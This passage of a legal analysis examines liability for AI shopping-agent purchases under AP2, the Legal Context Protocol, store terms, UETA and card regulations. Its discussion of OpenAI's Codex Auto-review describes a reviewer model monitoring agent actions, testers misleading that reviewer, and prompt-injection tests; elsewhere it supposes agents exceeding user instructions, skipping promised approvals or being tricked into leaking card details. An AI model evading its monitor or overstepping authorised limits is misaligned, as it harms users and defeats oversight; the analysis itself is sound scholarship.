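Verified mandates and receipts can show what the trusted surface displayed and signed, though the specification says they can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". A face scan establishes that someone with the user's face was holding the phone, but that person may not have read anything. The shopping agent also drafts the mandate from its own interpretation of what the user wants. If it turns "something cheap" into "under $150" and the user signs, the record will contain the same mistake.

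A merchant that follows AP2 must have a checkout mandate, so an agent without one could not complete the order for Luitel's shirt. But suppose the user had signed an open mandate the week before for clothes under $50, and it hadn't expired. The protocol leaves the agent to select which mandate applies. If the agent attached that one, every check would pass, although the user had said not to buy. The records would contain a valid signature, an order within the limit and a successful payment, and only the provider would have the user's instruction not to buy.

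Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, turn it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records linking the user's request to the merchant's and payment company's records.

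AP2 also does not specify how to handle disputes, so two companies that agree on every record of a purchase can still disagree about which of them should refund it.

### Recording the terms as well

A price limit covers little of what an agent agrees to. The payments news site PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges, all within the budget.

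The Legal Context Protocol is an attempt to record those choices. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration, launched it with the company Integra Ledger and others on June 24, 2026, according to a press release reproduced in Cejvan (2026), *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The association argues in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that systems for moving money and authorizing agents already work, but that a reliable record of the agreement is missing.

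The Legal Context Protocol has four levels. At Level 1, the merchant publishes a small file, at a standard web address, with the location of the terms. The protocol treats an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented, with no signature. At Level 3, someone signs a particular version of the terms at a recorded time. Level 4 adds arrangements for disputes, such as which forum hears them and which law applies. PYMNTS reports that the protocol also halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

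That halt restores a checkpoint where a mistake would be most expensive, and it interrupts the user rarely enough that they might read the request. But if the system measures the value of each charge separately, six bookings of $450 could complete most of a $3,000 vacation without triggering the halt.

The level 1 rule is only the protocol's own, and a court would still ask whether the user had agreed. The merchant has a better argument here than with gray text beside a button, because it put the terms where software would look for them and the software did look. But an agent that finds a term may not have authority to accept it. The agent could accept a cancellation policy as an ordinary part of booking a hotel, but it would have no more authority to accept an unusual term, such as a $500 charge for a bad review, than to accept the arbitration clause about junior high school bullying.

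The Legal Context Protocol site makes a stronger claim for level 3, that the buyer cannot later deny having consented. That is too strong when software holds the signing key. The signature would be useful proof that the agent accepted those exact terms at that time, but the user could still argue that the agent lacked the authority to accept them. The site acknowledges that some of the legal questions "remain doctrinal", which leaves them to courts and arbitrators.

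### A second model in the user's place

Mandates still need a person to sign something, whereas OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex hands individual decisions to another model. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, run commands and edit files in a chosen folder. It has to ask before doing anything more, such as connecting to an unfamiliar website. With Auto-review on, a separate Codex agent decides whether each requested action should run.

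According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough (OpenAI, 2026). So it has to judge what the user authorized, which is close to the question a court would ask about actual authority.

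When the reviewer refuses, it gives the agent a reason. The agent must then find a safer way or ask the user, and may not look for a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped and asked a person in three. A person therefore faced three requests instead of 720, consistent with the researchers' overall figure of about 200 times fewer stops.

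The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from March 2026. Users had approved all of these requests, perhaps without much thought, so the figure measures how often the reviewer agreed with them. It also measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

In safety tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent went too far, for instance by deleting data irreversibly or weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that tried to run hostile code or send data out. Counting every category of attack lowers that rate to 90.2%, though the researchers thought most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

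No group of people in the experiments described earlier refused as large a share of harmful requests as the reviewer model did. The tests differ too much for a ranking, but a model has an obvious advantage over a person who has already reviewed dozens of requests that morning. It also has weaknesses that a person lacks. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only the requests that reach it, so if a user has allowed every "python" command, it doesn't check any of them.

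### The app approvals that stayed with the user

In May 2026, the Auto-review documentation described an exception for computer use, in which Codex sees and operates desktop apps. Requests to use a particular app went directly to the user even when Auto-review was on.

The exception still appears to hold. In August, Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) described a new option that sends approval decisions to the reviewer without a change to the settings file, but this is a quicker way to turn on the same feature. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users to choose which desktop apps ChatGPT may use and to review the list of apps they always allow. The Codex release notes from late October to November 18 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) don't mention moving app approvals to the reviewer. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because release notes can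 omit changes.

The exception protects less than it seems to. It covers which app Codex may open, and a user who picks "Always allow" makes that decision only once. Requests to visit a new website through Codex's browser feature go to the reviewer.

For payments, OpenAI has instead moved toward requiring the user's approval before a purchase. On November 13, 2026, it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, described in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet gives the checkout a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. Even an always-on agent has to stop for this approval, and if the wallet releases the number only after the scan, the stop no longer depends on the model's judgment.

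### Whose approval it is

The user's manifestation is the earlier decision to turn the reviewer on, not the reviewer's approval of an action, because the user does nothing when the reviewer approves it. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, explains that users of the desktop app must enable the reviewer mode in the settings and then select it. That clear choice conveys that the user is willing to let the agent proceed without asking, but not that the user wants every action the reviewer approves.

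If a shop owner tells a clerk to do what the manager says, the manager's instructions give the clerk authority, within the limits of the manager's own. But a reviewing model can't fill the manager's role, because software can't be a legal agent. If the provider is the user's legal agent, it runs both the acting model and the reviewing model, and one part of a company can't enlarge the authority a customer gave the company by getting permission from another part.

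The approval is better understood as the provider's own act, like the second staff signature a bank requires before sending a large transfer. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", a description of the sandbox that also fits the law. A provider could still use the approval to show that it reasonably believed the user wanted the action, since a second model had read the conversation and agreed. This support is modest, because two models from one company, working from much the same transcript, are likely to share mistakes. A refusal would be stronger evidence against the provider, which would struggle to call its belief reasonable if its agent went ahead after its own reviewer had found no authorization.

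If a court treats the software as the user's tool, a reviewer model is part of that tool. When a person confirms an order at a checkpoint, someone can argue that the person reviewed it, so UETA's rule on contracts formed without human review doesn't apply. That argument isn't available when a model does the review. A reviewer model would be even worse for the rental applicants whose rejections an employee approved without reading, because no human would have been involved at all.

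A user's approval doesn't always override the reviewer's refusal. After a refusal, a Codex user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through Auto-review again. The reviewer can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Codex can export logs of approval decisions, along with the user's instructions and the results. In a dispute, an entry marked "approved" will be of little use until someone establishes whether the approval came from a person, a standing rule or the reviewer model.

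## Who bears the loss after an approval

The user, the store, the card issuer or the provider can bear the cost of a mistake, even when a log shows that a person approved the order. Suppose a user asks an agent for a 27-inch monitor for at most $320, and the agent orders a 24-inch one for $300. The agent might first show the request "24-inch monitor, $300", which the user approves without noticing the size. Or it might order without asking, although the provider had promised it would ask.

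The simplest remedy is to send the monitor back. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that when Target changed its terms to cover purchases by AI agents, a spokesperson said customers could return those purchases under its standard policy. If the monitor was a final-sale item and the store refuses to take it back, who loses the $300 depends on the store's terms, state law on electronic contracts and the rules for the card the agent used.

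### What a store's terms add

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on March 22, let customers use AI agents that both they and Target have expressly approved. A customer can allow such an agent to sign in, fill carts, place orders and start returns, within any limits the customer approves. The terms treat purchases by an agent "that you have authorized" as "transactions authorized by you".

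The words "that you have authorized" could describe the agent or the purchases. If they describe the agent, a customer who connects it has authorized everything it later buys. If they describe the purchases, the sentence is nearly a tautology. Thubron takes the broad view, under which customers pay even when the agent orders the wrong thing. Elsewhere in the same terms, Target treats an agent's actions as the customer's only "within the scope of your approved permissions" and tells customers to report anything outside that scope, which supports a narrower view. Courts usually interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it.

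Once the user has approved "24-inch monitor, $300", the clause adds little, because the approval already authorizes that monitor, even if the user approved it without reading the details. The clause mainly saves Target from having to prove an approval it never saw.

If the agent never asked for approval, the clause is more useful to Target. Target can rely instead on the general permission to place orders that the user gave when connecting the agent. Apparent authority might produce the same result, but with a contract term Target doesn't have to show that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable.

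The limits the user set with Target still count, because Target commits to judging disputes by the permissions in effect at the time, along with other evidence and the applicable law. If the user had set a $200 cap when connecting the agent, a $300 order would fall outside the permissions. The instruction to buy a 27-inch monitor and the provider's promise to ask first are not permissions in Target's system, so they would probably not help the user.

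Users of a general browser agent may have even less protection. Target prohibits agents it hasn't approved and forbids customers from sharing their passwords with third parties. A customer who logs a browser agent into a Target account therefore breaks the terms and remains responsible for everything that happens under the account.

Other companies also make users responsible for checking, as Google does with its Chrome agent. Thubron reports that Walmart warns customers that its shopping assistant can make mistakes and tells them to verify purchases. ConductAtlas' *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) found that Target still required users to review agent activity in August, and that 211 of the 343 platforms ConductAtlas tracks have clauses of this general type. Many of these clauses concern checking a chatbot's answers, which is a much smaller burden than watching an agent spend money.

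A clause that puts the loss on the user is also most useful to the provider when its agent failed to ask. If the agent made an accurate request and the user approved it, the user would struggle to show that the provider broke its promise. If the agent skipped the checkpoint, the provider would be using the clause to make the user bear the loss from the provider's own failure, and a court would have more reason to refuse to enforce it. The provider may also have its own dispute with the company that supplies the underlying model. Stern and Greenwood found that many model companies' terms put substantial liability on the businesses that build shopping agents with their models.

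### The right that a confirmation screen removes

Section 10 of UETA offered little help in the flight example, but it gives individuals a right that no store can remove by contract. Under section 10(2), an individual can undo an order caused by a mistake "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly and return the goods unused. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002) reproduces the rule with the drafters' comments.

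The rule clearly covers a store's own shopping assistant. Suppose a customer who wants one monitor mistakenly asks the assistant for two, and it orders them immediately. The customer can undo the order because the error was the customer's, the assistant belongs to the store, and the customer had no chance to fix the mistake.

If the assistant had instead shown "Two monitors, $600. Place order?", the customer would have lost that right by approving. A store can't contract out of section 10(2), but the drafters gave a confirmation screen as an example of a safeguard that takes an order outside it. They wanted to encourage businesses to build such safeguards.

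The statute requires only an opportunity to correct the error, so it probably doesn't matter whether the customer read the screen. The screen's content should matter, though, because a bare "Allow this purchase?" gives the customer nothing to correct. The drafters described a screen showing "all the information the individual initially approved".

### Whether section 10 covers the user's own agent

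Stern and Greenwood think section 10(2) also protects users from mistakes made by their own shopping agents. On their reading, users can reverse a transaction if the agent's provider gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, whatever the provider's terms say. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view and adds that users have this right even if they made the error themselves.

Section 10(2) applies only if the individual made the error. Under the drafters' comment, a mistake by the electronic agent is a "system error" governed by other rules.

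Section 10(2) requires a human error, and there was none in the version where the agent never asked, because the software chose the wrong size. A user who approved the wrong size did make an error, but the claim still fails because the approval request gave them an opportunity to prevent it.

The words "another person" are also a problem for the user. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it, which suggests that a shopping agent belongs to its user. The user could reply that the agent belongs to the provider, but section 10(2) requires the user to notify the "other person" and return what that person supplied. The provider didn't supply the monitor, so the rule makes sense only if the other person is the seller.

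A few states changed the wording. *Effect of change or error* in the Nevada Revised Statutes omits "by the individual", so it covers any error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent. A Nevada user could argue that their software made an error in dealing with the store's website, which is an electronic agent. The store would answer that its checkout page gave the software a chance to correct the order before the last click.

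The *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 1999) refer to the electronic agent "of a person" instead of "another person" but keep the requirement that the individual made the error. Illinois uses the uniform wording (Illinois General Assembly). New York, the only state that has not adopted UETA, has no section 10.

Stern and Greenwood's practical advice to let users review an order before it is final is sound even if their reading of the statute is wrong. They acknowledge that these rules are largely untested. Neither providers nor users can safely assume that a missing checkpoint gives the user a right under section 10(2).

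### A checkpoint that the store agreed to

Section 10(1) is more promising for the user because it covers machine errors as well as human ones. It applies when the two parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other would have caught the error by following it but didn't, the first party can undo the order.

Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a consumer who agrees on a spending limit with an online store. If the store agreed to check with the consumer before accepting a larger order but didn't, the consumer could have grounds to reverse the purchase. UETA's definition of a security procedure is wide enough to cover this check, since it includes callbacks and other acknowledgments, and the drafters thought even a phone call could qualify.

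The provider's own checkpoint would usually not qualify under section 10(1), because the store never agreed to it. If the user and the store had agreed that the store would confirm any order over $250 with the user, the $300 monitor would be a good case for that section. Unlike section 10(2), this rule can be changed by contract.

If neither rule applies, section 10(3) leaves the dispute to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. The parties can't vary section 10(3) by agreement, but that protection is limited because the law of mistake itself lets a contract assign the risk of a mistake to one side. It also puts the risk on a person who knows that their information is limited and goes ahead anyway, which is a good description of a user who presses "Approve" without reading.

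A user whose agent never asked for confirmation has a better argument against bearing the loss, because they made no decision about the order. The store would answer that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. Stern and Greenwood ask whether customers accept that risk simply by using an agent, and courts have not settled the question.

### If the agent paid by debit card

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if they report the problem quickly and $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. Federal law doesn't let a store or provider take these protections away by contract.

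The difficulty is the definition of "unauthorized", which BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* reproduces. A transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the access device, such as a card or PIN, to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond the permission they were given.

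Under that rule, the user would probably pay for the monitor in both versions, so the approval record hardly matters. A company counts as a person, so typing a debit card number into the provider's product looks like giving the company an access device. If the software is only the user's tool, the user made the transfer, and it wasn't unauthorized either.

Goodwin considers this largely settled, but *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, treats it as open and asks whether a consumer who connects an agent has really "provided" an access device. Goodwin's view is stronger if the user handed over a card number. If the agent received only a token for one purchase from one store, the user can argue that they never gave the provider a general means of spending from the account.

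Fraud can change who bears the loss. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a consumer whom a thief tricks into sharing account details has not furnished an access device. The outcome is less clear if planted text tricks the agent into giving the thief those details. Treating the agent as the user's tool would help the user, since the thief would then have obtained the details from the user by fraud.

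Disconnecting the agent at the provider or in the store's settings doesn't count as notice to the bank. A user who stops trusting an agent should also tell the bank, because under Regulation E the user's liability ends with that notice.

Business accounts have weaker protection. Goodwin explains that if a bank and its business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized the payment.

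### If the agent paid by credit card

Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove that a disputed use was authorized. A use doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority or, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014), if the cardholder benefited from it.

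If the user approved "24-inch monitor, $300", the issuer can argue that the agent had actual authority. If the agent never asked, it had no actual authority to buy that size, so the issuer must rely on apparent authority, which depends on state law. The approval record therefore matters much more for a credit card than for a debit card.

Older cases suggest that issuers will often succeed without a record. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card, but not for charter flights. The pilot used it for charters anyway, and a federal appeals court held the company liable because fuel sellers could reasonably assume the pilot was allowed to use the card. An AI agent that has the user's card and ignores the user's limits is in a similar position to the pilot.

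In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004, available on FindLaw), an employee ran up unauthorized charges on a company card. The court held that the company created apparent authority by repeatedly paying its statements, not by failing to check them. A user who pays several card bills that include an agent's unapproved purchases will find it harder to dispute the next such purchase.

The user should also leave the monitor in its box, because courts can take a broad view of "benefit". The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account, and so couldn't claim that the use was unauthorized.

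Regulation Z may also let the user dispute the charge. Goodwin explains that cardholders can dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The store delivered what the order described, so the user's better argument is that they refused the monitor promptly. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the cardholder and the store loses the money. Goodwin warns merchants that some customers will dispute charges simply because they dislike what the agent chose.

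When a cardholder disputes a payment made by an agent, the merchant has to fight the chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the payment back. Davis Wright Tremaine says the merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the cardholder properly authorized the payment. The best evidence is usually in the provider's log, which the merchant can't see. According to Goodwin, Visa now requires providers of agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions and keep records. Goodwin also advises that a ticked box alone is not enough. The record should show what the user reviewed and when.

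ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to require approval before every purchase and to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals. This is sensible, since a saved instruction for a 27-inch monitor may be the user's best evidence if the agent orders a different size. Requiring approval can also prevent mistakes, but if the user approves a wrong order, that approval can be used as evidence against them.

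### What banks and card companies offer

On September 22, 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and NatWest, published principles for purchases by AI agents. They said that it is unclear who is responsible for losses and that dispute processes leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks also said consumers don't know whether they are protected or whom to contact. Banks have an interest in sharing these losses with AI companies, but the monitor dispute supports their complaint. The store and the bank see only an order, while the company that knows what went wrong may not be part of the card dispute.

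The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks also warned that agents could steer shoppers toward payment methods with weaker protection. The Consumer Bankers Association makes a similar point about new cryptocurrency-based payment systems, which may be cheaper but lack the card networks' refund rules. If an approval request shows the item and price but not the payment method, the user could lose those protections without warning.

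American Express has announced cover for errors by AI agents (*The next generation of commerce*, 2026). The agent must be registered and must send the company a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase departs from that intent, American Express will refund the full price and other reasonable costs, once the cardholder has tried to return the item where possible. It may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice".

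American Express described its protection against incorrect AI purchases as a future benefit, on a page that did not yet give full terms. In November, Kiplinger described the company as the only credit card provider offering such protection, so the cover may have started since. Users should check that their agent is on the company's list before relying on the cover.

If the agent sent American Express "27-inch monitor, up to $320" and then bought a 24-inch one without asking, the user would have a strong claim. If the user had also approved "24-inch monitor, $300", the claim would depend on which of the two counts as the purchase intent. If the later approval counts, the order matches it and there is no error to cover. Stores can also share the contents of the cart, but an American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that this is optional.

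The table sets out who is likely to bear the $300 loss at each layer, assuming that the store has refused a return.

| Layer | User approved "24-inch monitor, $300" | Agent never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Store terms like Target's | User | User, unless the order broke a limit set with the store |
| UETA section 10 | User | User in most states; the store if it skipped an agreed check |
| Debit card, Regulation E | User | Probably the user |
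| Credit card, Regulation Z | User | Often the user; the store if the dispute succeeds |
| American Express cover, once available | Depends on which record counts | American Express |
| Claim against the provider | Probably the user | Provider, if it promised to ask |

### Whether the user is the right person to pay

One justification for making the approving user bear the loss is that they were best placed to catch the error. They can read a one-line confirmation before the money is sent, and often nobody else knows what they would accept. UETA's drafters used the same idea in section 10(1), which works against the party "in the best position" to have avoided the problem.

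The strength of this argument depends on the price of the order. Suppose an agent gets two orders in 100 wrong and each mistake costs the full price. At $300 an order, the mistakes cost $600 per 100 orders. Volunteers who saw a short description caught about 45% of planted violations. If the user catches the same share of mistakes and spends 16 seconds on each request, 27 minutes of reading saves $270 on $300 orders but only $5.40 on $6 orders. Checking is worth the user's time for the expensive orders but not for the cheap ones.

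The provider is also well placed to prevent errors. It controls how often the agent gets things wrong, what approval requests show and how often they arrive. Improving any of these helps every customer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure despite having little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

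An approval request that summarizes the order badly misleads the user in the same way. If the request had read "Monitor, $300", the user could not have found the mistake by reading it, but the log would still show an approval. The same is true of the invoice rows that an agent copied several steps before it asked to send the file. Blaming the user in those cases protects the provider but does not prevent further errors.

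The comparison is less convincing when the user approved "24-inch monitor, $300". The user could see the decisive fact on the screen, could have said no, and had chosen to use the agent. A shopper also has far more control over a purchase than an operator has over a reactor in an emergency.

But the provider also had the information needed to catch the error, since the user had asked for 27 inches. Its software could have compared that size with the one in the order before showing the confirmation request. If the provider is the user's legal agent, it also owes a duty of care, so the user could argue that approving the order did not excuse the careless choice. The user is clearly better placed to catch an error only when it concerns something the provider didn't know, such as the width of the desk.

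American Express draws roughly the same line. It covers departures from a user's stated intent but warns that it may not cover disappointment over whether a product was the "best". After an approval, this distinction would still apply only if the user's original instruction still counted. A request reading "You asked for 27 inches. This one is 24. Buy it anyway?" would give the user a real choice, and a user who approved it would have a weak claim against anyone.
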